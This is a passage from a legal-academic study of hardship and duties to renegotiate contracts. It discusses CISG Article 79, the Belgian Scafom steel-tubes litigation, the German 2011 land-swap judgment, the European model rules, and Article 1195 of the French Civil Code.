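His own arguments are more practical. He argues that the line between impossible and almost impossible performance can be very fine, and that a court doesn't have to draw it if the same article applies to both. He also argues that a comprehensive sales code should address such a central problem. He cautiously cites the words "or its consequences" as support, since indirect consequences often make performance more onerous without preventing it. This evidence is weak, because the phrase describes what a party must overcome and does not define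 an impediment.

The early cases are hard to assign to either side because the party asking for relief nearly always lost. In 1993 a court in Monza, Italy, said that Article 79 did not govern hardship, although the convention did not apply to the contract before it. In 1995 a Belgian court in Hasselt refused to excuse a party after the price fell by 20 per cent, reasoning that price changes are foreseeable and that a loss does not prevent performance. The second reason would exclude hardship altogether. In 1997 a Hamburg court held a seller of Chinese iron molybdenum to its contract although the market price had roughly tripled. It said that a speculative trade required a higher threshold, which implies that some price rise could be enough. In 2001 the Colmar court of appeal found a fall of 50 per cent insufficient.

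UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, notes in its digest of decisions that several earlier courts required performance to be nearly impossible before they would excuse a party. When the CISG Advisory Council adopted Opinion 7 in October 2007, it knew of no court that had excused a party because of hardship.

### A week in March 2004

Scafom International, a Dutch company, bought steel tubes for scaffolding from Exma, a French company that later became Lorraine Tubes. The tubes went to a plant in Belgium for processing. According to the Commercial Court Tongeren's *Scafom International BV & Orion Metal BVBA v. Exma CPI SA* (2005), Scafom would send a purchase order with the quantity, price and delivery date, and Exma would stamp it, add its own order number and fax it back. Exma sent its general conditions only afterwards. These allowed it to adjust the price if its own purchase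 costs rose significantly. The court held that the conditions came too late to form part of the contracts, so the prices were fixed.

The price of steel then rose by 70 per cent. On 18 March 2004 Exma announced by fax that it had to recalculate its prices for April. On 23 March it sent a new price for each order, with an average increase of 48 per cent, and said it would have to cancel any order whose new price Scafom did not accept. The companies met on 24 March without result. The next day Exma wrote that it would deliver no more steel unless Scafom accepted the increase without reservation. Scafom's lawyers refused on 29 March and went to court two days later.

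| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2004 | Tongeren, interim order | Exma must deliver; Scafom pays the agreed price plus half the increase |
| 25 January 2005 | Tongeren, full judgment | No excuse under Article 79, but half the increase stands for deliveries after the interim order |
| 29 June 2006 | Antwerp court of appeal | The convention does not settle the matter; the parties must argue about which national law applies |
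| 15 February 2007 | Antwerp court of appeal | French law applies; Scafom owes 450,000 euros for refusing to renegotiate |
| 19 June 2009 | Belgian Supreme Court | Scafom's appeal fails, for different reasons |

Under the interim order, Exma faced a penalty of 25,000 euros for each day of delay on overdue deliveries. Malfliet (2010) adds that Scafom had to put its half of the increase on deposit.

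In its full judgment, the Tongeren court thought that Exma should have foreseen the rise, because the price adjustment clause in its general conditions proved that it had considered the possibility. This is a severe test, since any business that drafts a careful clause and fails to get it into the contract would lose the protection of Article 79 as well. Exma's costs had previously varied by up to 10 per cent, and a business that prepares for such movements has not necessarily foreseen a rise of 70 per cent. The court nevertheless let Exma keep half the increase on the later deliveries, because Exma had made them under constraint and the result was compatible with equity. Although the court had refused to recognise hardship, it divided the cost much as a court might after finding hardship.

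The Antwerp court of appeal went further in Exma's favour. It held that French law, through the duty of good faith, required the parties to renegotiate when an unforeseeable event made performance excessively onerous for one of them. Scafom had rejected every increase and made no counter-offer, which the court treated as a breach of contract. The French courts had not recognised so broad a duty. In *Huard* the oil company's own pricing had contributed to the dealer's problem, whereas neither Scafom nor Exma had caused the price of steel to rise.

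Nobody could know what price the talks would have produced, so the Antwerp judges assessed the damages "in equity" at 450,000 euros. Scafom's deposit of 332,576 euros counted towards this sum. If the deposit was half of the increase that Exma had claimed on those deliveries, the full increase was about 665,000 euros and the award covered roughly two-thirds of it. Although the court called the money damages, it had in effect raised the price by about a third.

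### The gap and the duty to renegotiate

Scafom then appealed on points of law, arguing that Article 79 lists the only excuses the convention allows and that the Antwerp court had put national law above the convention. In *Scafom International BV v. Lorraine Tubes S.A.S* (2009), the Belgian Supreme Court rejected both Scafom's reading and the Antwerp court's use of French law, but it let the 450,000-euro award stand. Opinion 20, the Council's 2020 opinion on hardship, is therefore misleading when it describes the appeal ruling as overturned.

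The Supreme Court held that a change of circumstances can be an impediment under Article 79 if it was not reasonably foreseeable and clearly adds a disproportionate burden to performance. It also held that the convention does not fully determine what follows. Article 7(2) requires courts to fill such a gap from the general principles behind the convention, and allows them to turn to national law only if there are none. The court found such a principle in the UNIDROIT Principles, under which a party in hardship may ask for renegotiation. The Antwerp judges could therefore decide that Scafom "must renegotiate".

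Dai (2016), in *A Case Analysis of Scafom International BV v Lorraine Tubes S.A.S*, calls this use of Article 79 contentious. The weakest step is the court's reliance on the UNIDROIT Principles. Article 7(2) refers to the general principles on which the convention is based. The Supreme Court instead relied on those that "govern the law of international trade", which is a much wider category. UNIDROIT first published its Principles 14 years after states adopted the convention, so the convention's drafters could not have built on them. In Opinion 20, the Council makes a similar objection and adds that the Principles are not a record of trade usage, which would have been another way to bring them into the contract.

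The court could have stayed within the convention by relying on good faith. Article 7(1) mentions good faith only as a guide to interpretation, but UNCITRAL points to many other provisions that reflect it. For example, a seller may not withdraw an offer if the buyer has reasonably relied on it staying open. A court could infer from such rules that the parties must co-operate when a contract runs into serious trouble. But each rule covers a narrow situation, so together they give only weak support for a duty to discuss a higher price. Scholars also disagree on whether Article 7(1) requires the parties themselves to act in good faith.

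Even if the UNIDROIT Principles apply, they do not clearly produce the Belgian result. They do not expressly oblige the other party to join talks, and a request for talks does not in itself justify withholding performance. Five days after its first fax, Exma threatened to cancel orders, and two days later it refused to make further deliveries. The Antwerp court noted that Exma's letters had offered only a choice between the new price and cancellation, but it excused Exma because the parties had met and Scafom had refused to change its position. The Supreme Court did not examine whether Exma's conduct complied with the Principles it was applying.

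Other critics, including Magnus, think that 70 per cent is too low, and the French Cour de cassation refused relief in 2015 after a rise of 118 per cent. The Belgian case is probably less important on this point than it looks. The Supreme Court accepted the appeal judges' finding that the imbalance was serious, which rested on figures from Exma that Scafom had not disputed, but it did not set 70 per cent as a threshold.

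Scafom pointed out that Exma already had some of the tubes in stock when prices rose. The Antwerp judges gave this only limited weight, because a trader has to replace its stock at current prices. Under the Council's Opinion 20, by contrast, a seller that received the goods before the price rise may not hold them back to sell at a larger profit. The Council's view is more convincing for the tubes in stock, because Exma had already paid the old price for them and stood to miss a gain rather than suffer a loss.

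### Two opinions from one Council

Opinion 7, for which Alejandro Garro of Columbia University was rapporteur, came out 20 months before the Belgian judgment. It states that hardship may qualify as an impediment and that a court may then grant "further relief" consistent with the convention and its general principles. In explaining this relief, the last comment says that "one may infer" a duty to renegotiate from the obligation to interpret the convention in good faith. If the talks fail, the convention gives a court no guidelines for revising the contract. But according to the comment, Article 79(5) might allow the court to determine what the parties owe each other, and so to adapt the terms.

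Many readers have taken this comment as support for a duty to renegotiate, although it devotes only one tentative sentence to the duty. Its use of Article 79(5) is harder to accept, because that provision only preserves rights a party already has under the convention, and those do not include a right to a new price.

Opinion 20 rejected both suggestions in February 2020. Under the opinion, hardship remains an impediment, but the parties have no duty to renegotiate, and a court may neither adapt the contract nor end it. The rapporteur, Edgardo Muñoz, had argued against a duty to renegotiate in 2019, together with Ingeborg Schwenzer, a member of the Council.

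Besides the general doubts about forcing people to negotiate, the Council gives reasons specific to the convention. Article 79 provides no penalty for refusing to talk. The articles that list each party's remedies do not include adaptation, which the drafters had rejected. Article 50 lets a buyer reduce the price of defective goods, but that corrects the seller's breach, whereas adaptation would burden a party that has done nothing wrong. A court does not need to end the contract, because the convention lets a party do so by declaration, which is faster and more certain than waiting for a judgment.

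Because the Council sees no gap, it has to find all the consequences of hardship in the convention's own provisions. For the most important one, that a buyer cannot demand performance while the hardship lasts, it goes beyond the text of Article 79 and relies on reasonableness and good faith. If those principles can take away a right that paragraph 5 appears to preserve, it is not obvious why they can never support a duty to renegotiate. The Council can answer that barring a claim is a smaller step than creating a new obligation enforceable by damages.

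The Council also expects the parties to have good reasons to negotiate anyway. In its example, a seller whose cost doubles from 100 to 200 offers to deliver for 150. The buyer refuses, buys elsewhere for 200 and sues for the 100 it paid above the contract price. The seller wins if the court thinks the buyer should have accepted 150 to limit its loss, as Article 77 requires. The table assumes a contract price of 100 and ignores profit margins.

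| Outcome | Seller's loss per unit | Buyer's extra cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Seller must deliver at 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Hardship excuses the seller; buyer pays 200 elsewhere | 0 | 100 |
| Parties agree on 150 | 50 | 50 |

If both parties think a court is equally likely to accept or reject the hardship claim, each expects to lose 50 on average, and they can get the same result without a lawsuit by agreeing on a price of 150. But courts applying Article 79 have almost always rejected such claims. A buyer that thinks the seller has a one-in-ten chance of winning expects refusal to cost it only 10 on average, plus legal costs, so it has little reason to offer 50. The buyer's incentive to renegotiate is strongest when the seller has a very strong case.

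*Scafom* and Opinion 20 therefore differ in practice mainly in how they treat a buyer that refuses a reasonable offer. In Belgium, the buyer had to pay damages. Under Opinion 20, it may lose its own claim but owes the seller nothing.

Opinion 20 can also leave a seller unsure whether it will have to deliver, because its excuse lasts only as long as the hardship and the court cannot end the contract. If the buyer does not end it either, the seller may have to deliver at the old price once costs fall. This is reasonable for a single shipment, but it makes planning difficult for a seller with years of deliveries ahead.

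### The return of national law

Magnus rejects the Council's limits on remedies. He thinks an excuse from performance is often unsuitable, especially for a long-term contract, because it puts the whole risk on one party. He derives a duty of co-operation from the convention's good-faith principle. The parties should first readjust the contract themselves, and if they cannot agree, a judge should do it. The party asking for relief must normally prove that full performance would ruin it. This strict condition addresses part of the Council's concern about certainty, but it does not explain where a court gets a power that the drafters declined to give it.

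*Elephant in the Room*, an article in the *European Business Law Review*, criticizes Opinion 20 from the opposite direction. It argues that the Council's reading rests mainly on a wish to keep national law out, which is not a good reason to find hardship in Article 79. It argues that the history, wording and purpose of Article 79 all exclude hardship. It concludes that the convention has a gap, which national law must fill except in rare cases where a trade usage applies.

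*Scafom* illustrates the result the Council wanted to avoid. The same fixed price could have had three different legal consequences, depending on which country's law the court's conflict rules selected. Belgian law at the time would have favoured Scafom, because Belgium's Supreme Court had repeatedly rejected imprévision since 1921. French law, as the Antwerp judges understood it, made Scafom liable for refusing to negotiate. Dutch law, the buyer's own, recognises hardship but imposes no duty to renegotiate.

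Some lawyers argue instead that national hardship rules can apply through Article 4, which leaves the validity of a contract to national law, since some Scandinavian legal systems treat hardship as a question of validity. The Council rejected this argument in 2007 because validity concerns defects present from the start, while hardship arises from events after signing.

The concern about uniformity is a good reason to prefer an answer within the convention if the text allows one, but it does not show that the answer must be Opinion 20's. A rule that courts should divide the loss would also be uniform if courts everywhere followed it. The Council also cannot bind courts, so a judge who finds the opinion's remedies too harsh may decide that the convention has a gap and apply a more familiar national rule.

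### Recent decisions and the price of sea bass

Courts have continued to use Article 79 sparingly. According to Magnus, a court in the Dutch province of Limburg refused to excuse a party in March 2023, as did the Munich court of appeal in October 2023 and the Versailles court of appeal in May 2024. He also cites a February 2023 arbitral award from Cairo as support for the view that the article covers hardship.

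He is equally strict about Brexit. New customs duties and procedures made trade between Britain and the European Union less profitable from 2021, but they rarely made performance ruinous. A company that signed a contract after the 2016 referendum could also have foreseen such difficulties.

The best-documented recent dispute about a price shock ended without a ruling on hardship. *Chilean Sea Bass Inc. v. Kendell Seafood Imports, Inc.* (2024), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Rhode Island, concerned Antarctic toothfish, which is sold as Chilean sea bass. In January 2020 Kendell, an American importer, agreed to buy most of the catch of three ships at $21 a kilo. The final invoices came to $6.05 million. In March American restaurants closed, and Kendell stopped paying and said it could not take the fish because it had nowhere to store them.

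Pedro Grimaldi, who had negotiated the sale for the seller, offered to cut the price by 6 dollars a kilo. Kendell agreed within a week of its first letter and took the fish. Nobody recorded the new price in writing. The seller later sued for 2.55 million dollars, the unpaid part of the original price, and argued that Grimaldi had no authority to lower it.

The court had to decide whether Grimaldi could change the price and whether he had done so. It did not have to decide whether closed restaurants were an impediment, because Article 29 lets the parties modify a contract by mere agreement. According to Magnus, the court upheld the reduction to 15 dollars. That lowered the total to about 4.08 million dollars, of which Kendell had paid 3.5 million. Buckle (2024), in *Second lawsuit filed in battle over US imports of Chilean seabass*, puts Kendell's loss in court at more than 575,000 dollars,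 which matches the balance at the lower price.

Magnus uses the case to test his own proposal. Article 79 would not ordinarily have helped Kendell, because the closures did not stop it from paying and a buyer normally bears the risk that it cannot resell. But if the fish had been useless to Kendell and the full price could easily have ruined it, Magnus would have halved the price for the whole catch to about 3.02 million dollars, roughly a million less than the parties had agreed by telephone.

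## The German land-swap judgment of 2011: can a duty to negotiate be enforced?

The Belgian courts made the buyer of the steel tubes pay 450,000 euros for refusing to renegotiate. Two years later, in *Störung der Geschäftsgrundlage* (2011), Germany's Bundesgerichtshof also held that a party can owe damages for refusing to cooperate in adapting a contract. It awarded 1,761.08 euros, the cost of the other party's lawyer. The judgment matters mainly for its reasoning, because the court had to explain how such a duty could be enforced.

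### Ten thousand missing square metres

On 4 November 2008 a city and a landowner agreed to swap land. The city gave a plot of 28,699 square metres, and the owner promised an unmeasured area of "about 28,699" square metres, marked on a plan attached to the contract. The city also agreed to surface a path on the owner's land with bitumen. Both sides excluded liability for defects and gave no guarantee of size.

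A survey then put the marked area at only 18,632 square metres, 35 per cent less than the parties had assumed. By then the owner was already registered as the proprietor of the city's plot. The city asked him to adapt the contract and made a proposal. He neither accepted it nor made his own, and in January 2010 the city declared that it was withdrawing from the contract. It sued for the return of its plot or, failing that, for 18,120.60 euros, which is 1.80 euros per missing square metre. The owner counterclaimed for his path.

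The city won its plot back at first instance but lost in the Hamm court of appeal, which held that the rules on defective goods displaced section 313 and that the parties had contracted out of those rules. The Bundesgerichtshof disagreed, holding that the plan decides what changes hands when a contract describes land by both a scale plan and an approximate size. The city was therefore getting the land it had agreed to take, and that land had no defect. The city's mistake was about the exchange ratio. It had assumed a swap of one square metre for one, and the owner had either shared that assumption or noticed it without objecting. The parties' exclusion of liability for size did not settle who bore the risk that this ratio was wrong. It also did not matter that the error probably came from the city's own drawing.

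The marked area was already that small when the parties signed, so this was a shared mistake under section 313(2), like the rouble loan in Moscow, rather than hardship. But the court derived the duty to cooperate from the general claim to adaptation in section 313(1), so its reasoning applies to hardship too. The main practical difference is that the city's loss stayed the same while the parties argued, whereas the heat supplier described earlier loses about 667,000 euros a month.

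### What the landowner should have done

The court held that the party that benefits from the imbalance has a contractual duty to help adapt the contract. The landowner could, for example, have given back part of the city's plot, so that each side would have given up 18,632 square metres.

A breach of this duty can lead to damages. The owner was in default because he had ignored a request that the city sent itself. The city hired a lawyer only afterwards, so he had to pay the fees, even though the lawyer made one last request for adaptation, then withdrew from the contract and demanded the plot instead. The order of events mattered because, if the lawyer had sent the first request, the city would have incurred that cost before the owner was in default.

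However, the owner's silence did not entitle the city to withdraw under section 313(3), because the city could reasonably have sued for an adaptation. The city also could not rely on the general right to withdraw when the other party fails to perform, because section 313(3) is the more specific rule. The court, citing a 1968 decision on a building contract, left room for an exception where the disadvantaged party would otherwise have to continue under unreasonable terms and suffer further losses. The heat supplier fits that exception much better than the city did.

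A party whose request is refused can draft the change it considers fair and ask the court to order the other side to consent to it, instead of suing directly for what it would receive under the changed contract.

The city nevertheless got its plot back because of how the owner had defended the case. He had argued that the city had no rights, but never, as a fallback, that the court should adapt the contract rather than dissolve it if section 313 applied. Since he had a duty to cooperate, the court treated this omission as agreement to the city's proposal to undo the swap. Adaptation normally comes first because dissolving a contract interferes more deeply with the parties' freedom, but that reason disappears if neither party wants to keep the contract. Any willingness by the owner to make concessions in a settlement did not count as an objection. He also lost his claim to the path.

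His agreement was largely a fiction, since he had won in the court of appeal by insisting that the contract stood. Still, the ruling gives the duty some force, because a party that proposes nothing may end up with the other side's solution. A lawyer can avoid that result by asking for adaptation as a fallback.

### Two sides of one right

Several German commentaries had rejected a duty to negotiate because no court could enforce it. A court officer can seize money or hand over goods, they reasoned, but nobody can make a person bargain sincerely. The Bundesgerichtshof disagreed, treating the favoured party's duty to cooperate as the counterpart of the disadvantaged party's claim to adaptation. A party that sues for the adapted result therefore also enforces that duty.

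This is only a partial answer. A lawsuit can lead to a new price or the return of a plot, but not to negotiations or to a solution, such as the new boiler, that only the parties could work out. Only the threat of damages enforces the duty to negotiate.

In another respect, the German duty is stricter than an ordinary duty to renegotiate, which allows a party to attend the talks and reject every proposal. The landowner had to help achieve an adaptation that a court could otherwise impose, so he could not have avoided it by politely refusing each proposal.

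Some later accounts of German law do not fit the judgment well, because the court recognised that the favoured party had a duty to renegotiate and allowed damages for its breach. Schwenzer and Muñoz wrote in 2019 that the prevailing German view recognises no such duty. Kovač (2020), in *Duty to renegotiate in international commercial law and uncontemplated behavioural effects*, includes German law among the systems that take a cautious approach to it. Both accounts are easier to defend for the disadvantaged party. The court did not have to decide whether that party must ask for talks before it sues, because the city had asked.

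### What good faith requires in the talks

The landowner's case was easy because he never answered. It is harder to judge a party that attends the talks and keeps saying no.

Berger's *Renegotiation and Adaptation of International Investment Contracts* sets out an unusually detailed standard of 19 obligations. He derives them from clauses in which the parties have promised to renegotiate, and a duty that the law imposes without such a promise is unlikely to be stricter. The parties should make concrete proposals, give reasons for them, supply the relevant information and consider each other's interests. They should reply promptly and take expert advice on difficult questions. They should also keep to the rest of the contract and, except in an emergency, avoid presenting each other with a fait accompli during the talks. The steel company Exma would probably have failed that last requirement,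 because it stopped deliveries a week after first asking for more money.

How much each party must do depends on the circumstances. According to Berger, a party can do less if the other makes no effort, and can leave more of the proposals to the other if the other is better informed. Proposals must also become more specific as the talks go on. The heat supplier knows its own costs, so it should open with its figures and a suggested price. The customer can then question the figures or propose another price, but it should not simply repeat that the contract price is 100 euros.

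Neither party has to reach an agreement. Trans-Lex describes the duty to negotiate as one of best efforts. An arbitral tribunal applied a similar standard in a 1982 dispute between Kuwait and the oil company Aminoil, expecting good faith, sustained talks over a suitable period, awareness of the other side's interests and a persistent search for compromise. Berger accepts that a party may turn down a proposal for ordinary commercial reasons. He notes one German exception, under which the parties may have to agree if a clause defines the aim and criteria of the adjustment clearly enough.

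### Proving what the talks would have produced

Damages for refusing to negotiate are hard to prove because a party is free to reject any proposal. A party that refused to talk can argue that it would have rejected every proposal anyway, so its refusal to talk caused no loss.

Suppose the heat supplier asks for talks and the customer ignores the request for six months, during which the supplier delivers 50,000 units at 100 euros each. The supplier claims that talks would have led at once to a price of 150 euros. The result depends on what the court requires the supplier to prove.

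| The court's view of the lost talks (figures invented) | Damages (million euros) |
|---|---|
| The parties would have agreed on 150 euros at once | 2.5 |
| There was a 40 per cent chance of that agreement, and the court compensates for lost chances | 1.0 |
| The customer would have refused for legitimate reasons | 0 |

The Antwerp judges avoided this problem in the steel tubes case by assessing the damages "in equity". German courts can largely avoid it too, because they can decide what a fair adaptation would have been. If the court sets the price at 150 euros from the date of the request, the supplier recovers the 2.5 million as part of the price and needs damages only for the cost of going to court. Similarly, in the land-swap case, once the city had its plot back, the lawyer's fees were the only loss left to claim.

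### Damages, a condition of relief, or no duty

Article 6:111 of the Principles of European Contract Law (PECL) requires the parties to negotiate once performance has become excessively onerous, and a court may award damages for breach of this duty. If the parties do not agree within a reasonable period, the court may also adapt or end the contract.

The later Draft Common Frame of Reference (DCFR) replaced this duty with a condition of relief. Under Article III.-1:110, the debtor must first have tried, reasonably and in good faith, to negotiate a fair adjustment. The DCFR commentary, quoted in *The role of the court and of the parties* (Hijma, 2012), reports criticism of the PECL rule as "undesirably complicated and heavy".

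A third approach is to impose no duty to renegotiate. The CISG Advisory Council takes this view of the sales convention. Under the French code, a party may request renegotiation, but the other may refuse.

| Rule | The favoured party ignores a request | The disadvantaged party never makes one |
|---|---|---|
| PECL | May owe damages; the court may adapt or end the contract | Breaches the same duty |
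| DCFR | Owes no damages; the court may adapt or end the contract | Gets no relief |
| No duty (CISG Advisory Council) | Owes no damages, but may recover less for its own loss | Can still rely on hardship if it gives notice |
| German law since 2011 | May owe damages; the other party can sue for adaptation | Can still sue, on the prevailing view |

The DCFR rule is easier to apply than the PECL rule because a court only has to check whether the debtor made a serious attempt to negotiate, without calculating the loss caused by failed talks. But the rule puts pressure only on the party already in trouble. The favoured party can ignore a request to negotiate and wait to see whether the debtor will sue.

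That party may even be safer staying silent than talking. *Draft Common Frame of Reference (DCFR)* (2009), edited by von Bar, Clive and Schulte-Nölke, makes a person who is already negotiating liable for loss caused by bad faith, such as continuing with no real intention of reaching an agreement (Article II.-3:301). The article is among the rules on the period before a contract, so it may not cover renegotiation. If it does, a customer could owe damages for pretending to negotiate but not for never replying.

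### Losing rights instead of paying damages

Hijma proposes a solution for Dutch law that puts pressure on both sides without requiring proof of loss. Each party would have a lesser duty, which German lawyers call an *Obliegenheit*. A party that neglects it pays no damages but weakens its own legal position. A disadvantaged party that takes no constructive step would remain bound by the original terms, while a favoured party that refuses to discuss a change could no longer insist on them.

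He illustrates the idea with a department store in Utrecht. The retail group KBB had promised the city an ambitious branch of its Bijenkorf chain. Preparing the site took years, during which the population grew less than expected, wealthier customers moved away and competing shopping centres opened. KBB did not want to build a store that would lose a lot of money. The city replied that this was normal business risk, even if it ruined the company. In 1982 the Amsterdam court of appeal held that the city could not demand the original store, but that KBB had to look for another way to perform the contract that made sense for both sides. The court summoned the parties to discuss the options, and a more modest Bijenkorf opened a few years later.

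To encourage serious proposals, Hijma would also have the court choose from the solutions the parties put forward, even if it can think of a better one. Suppose the heat supplier asks for 150 euros, the customer insists on 100, and the judge thinks 135 would be fair. The supplier's figure is closer, so the price becomes 150. If the customer had offered 130, that would have become the price, saving the customer 20 euros a unit, or 2 million euros a year on 100,000 units. The landowner lost in a similar way, since the city had asked to undo the swap and he had suggested no alternative.

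This seems a better way to enforce cooperation than damages, because the favoured party risks losing something it values and the court does not have to guess what talks that never took place would have produced. It works less well against a party that already has everything it wanted and has no rights left to lose. The landowner was in that position, since he had received the city's plot and only the transfer of his path was outstanding.

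### The case against a duty

Schwenzer and Muñoz oppose both a duty to renegotiate and the DCFR's condition. They object that bad faith is difficult to prove and that a duty without a sanction is only a recommendation of good practice. They think the DCFR's condition does not suit international trade, where businesses need quick and certain answers. They also expect the parties will usually have negotiated before going to court anyway.

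They also argue, as Opinion 20 later did, that a buyer already has a reason to negotiate, because it may recover less in damages if it refuses a reasonable offer. They add that a seller has a similar reason, because if it refuses a reasonable offer from the buyer, its hardship plea will probably fail and it may owe full damages.

This works for a buyer that needs to claim damages, but the landowner had no such claim to lose. He was already the registered owner of the city's plot, and delay did him very little harm. The final judgment came about 20 months after the city's withdrawal. Schwenzer and Muñoz report that civil cases in OECD countries take 238 days on average at first instance and 788 days if there are appeals. They use these figures to argue that adaptation by a court comes too late, but the same delays also give a favoured party a reason not to negotiate.

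Their objection about proof is also weaker when a party does not reply at all, because a court can easily establish that someone received a request and sent no answer. The court could enforce a narrow duty to respond with reasons without judging the sincerity of every offer. A party could meet this duty with a token reply, but the other side would still know where it stood.

The disagreement may be smaller in practice than it looks. Schwenzer and Muñoz accept that a court may consider clear bad faith when it decides who pays the costs of the proceedings. The Bundesgerichtshof awarded only legal fees, though it called them damages. Schwenzer and Muñoz also suggest that the parties can agree on a penalty for breaking off talks in bad faith, or make negotiation or mediation a required step before a lawsuit. They concede that a judge would still have to decide whether the penalty was due.

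### How people behave when they can renegotiate

Kovač is concerned instead that legislators may have introduced duties to renegotiate without considering how they change the parties' behaviour. He suggests that game theory and behavioural economics may give reasons for caution, but acknowledges that much of the European literature favours such duties. Supporters expect them to save costs and prevent waste in long-term supply contracts. Critics reply that the duties do little for consumers, who can rarely bargain with a supplier or afford to sue one.

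A duty to renegotiate could backfire. A supplier whose costs have risen only a little might claim hardship and demand talks, and its customer could then pay something just to avoid a lawsuit over whether it had negotiated in good faith. Under the PECL the duty arises only if performance has become excessively onerous, but the customer may not know whether it has until a court decides. Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, could also make talks fail. A customer that regards 100 euros as the normal price will see 130 as a loss, even if heat costs 200 everywhere else. A legal duty can make that customer negotiate but is unlikely to change how it sees the price.

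Experimental evidence suggests that people often renegotiate without any duty to do so. In *Do Contract Remedies Affect Efficient Renegotiation?*, Bigoni, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) assigned 288 people to be buyers or sellers. Each pair had a contract at a price of 50 for goods that cost the seller 40. In some rounds the cost rose to 60, so the seller would lose 10 unless the pair made a new deal. For half of the participants, the buyer could insist on delivery, while for the other half, the seller could refuse to deliver and pay damages. Talks began only if both buyer and seller agreed, and lasted no more than 60 seconds.

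After a rise in costs, 94 per cent of the pairs entered talks and 85 per cent of those reached an agreement, so about four pairs in five made a new deal. The legal remedy made no significant difference to either rate. The sellers, who stood to lose if the talks failed, got worse prices and only 15 to 18 per cent of the available surplus.

These results support Schwenzer and Muñoz up to a point. Bigoni and colleagues did not compare people who had a duty to negotiate with people who had none, and they removed much of what makes real disputes difficult. Both players knew exactly what each would gain or lose, and enforcement was immediate and free. More importantly, a new deal always created 20 units of value to share. If the heat supplier and its customer discuss only the price, they may have nothing comparable to gain, since they would only be dividing a loss.

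The reason for the request may also matter. In *Unbundling Efficient Breach*, an earlier experiment with a version of the same game, people's willingness to renegotiate depended on whether the other side wanted to avoid a loss or pursue a better offer. Bigoni and colleagues report that people are generally more tolerant of a party trying to avoid a loss. This should help the heat supplier if it shows the customer accounts that prove the loss is real.

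## Article 1195 of the French Civil Code and its first ten years

Since 1 October 2016, Article 1195 of the French Civil Code has let the disadvantaged party in a private contract ask for new terms, which the other party may refuse. If they do not agree within a reasonable time, either may ask a judge to revise or end the contract. French civil judges had rejected any such power since the Canal de Craponne judgment of 1876. The law now relies on much the same readiness to renegotiate that Bigoni and colleagues observed in their experiment.

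### Why the government changed the rule

The government introduced Article 1195 in an ordinance of 10 February 2016. An ordinance is legislation that the government makes with Parliament's permission and then submits to Parliament for ratification. Parliament gave this permission in a law of 16 February 2015, which mentioned the possibility for the parties to adapt their contract after an unforeseeable change of circumstances.

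The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, describes the background to the reform in its *Commentaire, Décision n° 2023-1049 QPC du 26 mai 2023* (2023). Many scholars had criticised the old rule, and the government wanted to bring French law closer to foreign law and the European model rules. The report to the President that accompanied the ordinance called France one of the last countries in Europe not to recognise imprévision, and presented the new article as a way to correct major imbalances that arise during a contract. Small businesses had also complained that the code had no rule on hardship, a gap that mattered more to them than to large companies with carefully drafted clauses.

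The plan met early opposition. In a question published by the Assemblée nationale, a deputy asked whether the government had considered the danger of letting judges end long-term contracts, such as employment contracts, distribution agreements and commercial leases. The Paris lawyer Soulier thought the final text undermined the binding force of contracts (*Ordonnance du 10 février 2016 portant réforme du droit des contrats*, 2016).

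The ordinance does not apply to contracts signed before October 2016, so a supplier that signed a fifteen-year contract in September 2016 will remain subject to the old rule until 2031. For newer contracts, the ordinance also abolished *cause*, the concept the maintenance company in *Soffimat* had relied on when its costs rose. Article 1169, which replaced part of it, only concerns whether a party was promised something real in return when the contract was made.

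### What the disadvantaged party must prove

French Business Law's *Article 1195 of the French Civil Code* gives the text in French and English. The opening sentence contains all the conditions.

Article 1195 requires a change of circumstances that was "unforeseeable at the time the contract was concluded". The change can be economic, but a new law or a natural disaster can also qualify. The test is whether a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen both the event and its scale. Unlike the UNIDROIT Principles, Article 1195 does not expressly require the event to be beyond the disadvantaged party's control, but French lawyers commonly read it together with the definition of force majeure, which does.

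Performance must also have become "excessively onerous". The article sets no percentage, and the lower courts decide whether performance is excessively onerous as a question of fact, which the Cour de cassation does not review. The wording fits the heat supplier described earlier, which spends 180 euros to earn 100. It fits the buyer of building land less well, because a ban on building lowers the land's value but does not raise the price the buyer must pay. The UNIDROIT definition expressly covers both situations.

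Finally, the disadvantaged party must not have agreed to assume the risk. A party can agree to this in a clause, and perhaps also by omitting a clause that would have protected it. In an international sale decided in 2004, the Cour de cassation held that an experienced buyer should have provided for a guarantee or a revision of the contract, and bore the risk because it had not. That reasoning would defeat Article 1195 if judges applied it generally, because a party needs the article mainly when its contract has no such clause.

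### A request that the other party may refuse

A party that meets these conditions may ask the other to renegotiate. The article provides for the case where renegotiation "is refused or fails", so the other party has no duty to take part, and a refusal is not in itself a breach of contract. The Antwerp judges in the steel tubes case thought French law required much more.

The parties must still act in good faith, but French courts have not expected much of them. In a 2012 dispute over heating units, the Reims court of appeal found no proof that a buyer had acted in bad faith by postponing meetings about the price and not renegotiating it.

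A party that deliberately drags out the talks might be liable by analogy with Article 1112, which covers negotiations before a contract. But Article 1112 excludes compensation for the benefits expected from a deal and for the lost chance of obtaining them. The heat supplier in the earlier example, whose customer ignored its request for six months, could therefore claim neither the 2.5 million euros it would have gained from a new price nor the 1 million euros for the lost chance of that gain.

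Parliament later considered doing more to make the parties negotiate. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission mixte paritaire* (Houlié and Pillet, 2018) records the discussion in a joint committee of the two chambers. Sacha Houlié, who was in charge of the bill in the National Assembly, said that he and his Senate counterpart, François Pillet, had looked for another way to guarantee renegotiation but had not found one. It was hard to define what the parties would have to do, or to choose a penalty for a party that went to court without negotiating first.

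The disadvantaged party must continue to perform during the renegotiation. According to the official report, this discourages parties from raising hardship merely to gain time and preserves the binding force of the contract.

The Paris Court of Appeal held on 4 March 2022, in a ruling the Conseil constitutionnel cites, that if talks fail, only a judge deciding the merits can adapt, revise or end the contract. On that view, the heat supplier must keep delivering at a loss until it has a judgment. A supplier might argue that it can stop once talks have failed, because Article 1195 expressly requires it to keep performing only during renegotiation, but the ruling makes this argument difficult.

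### What the judge may do

If talks fail, the parties may agree to end the contract on a date and terms of their choice, as they always could. They may also jointly ask a judge to adapt it. Parties that cannot agree on a price will probably not often agree to let a judge set one. Jacques Bigot, a senator on the joint committee, was more optimistic and expected one party to go to court and the other to join the request once both realised that ending the contract was not the best solution.

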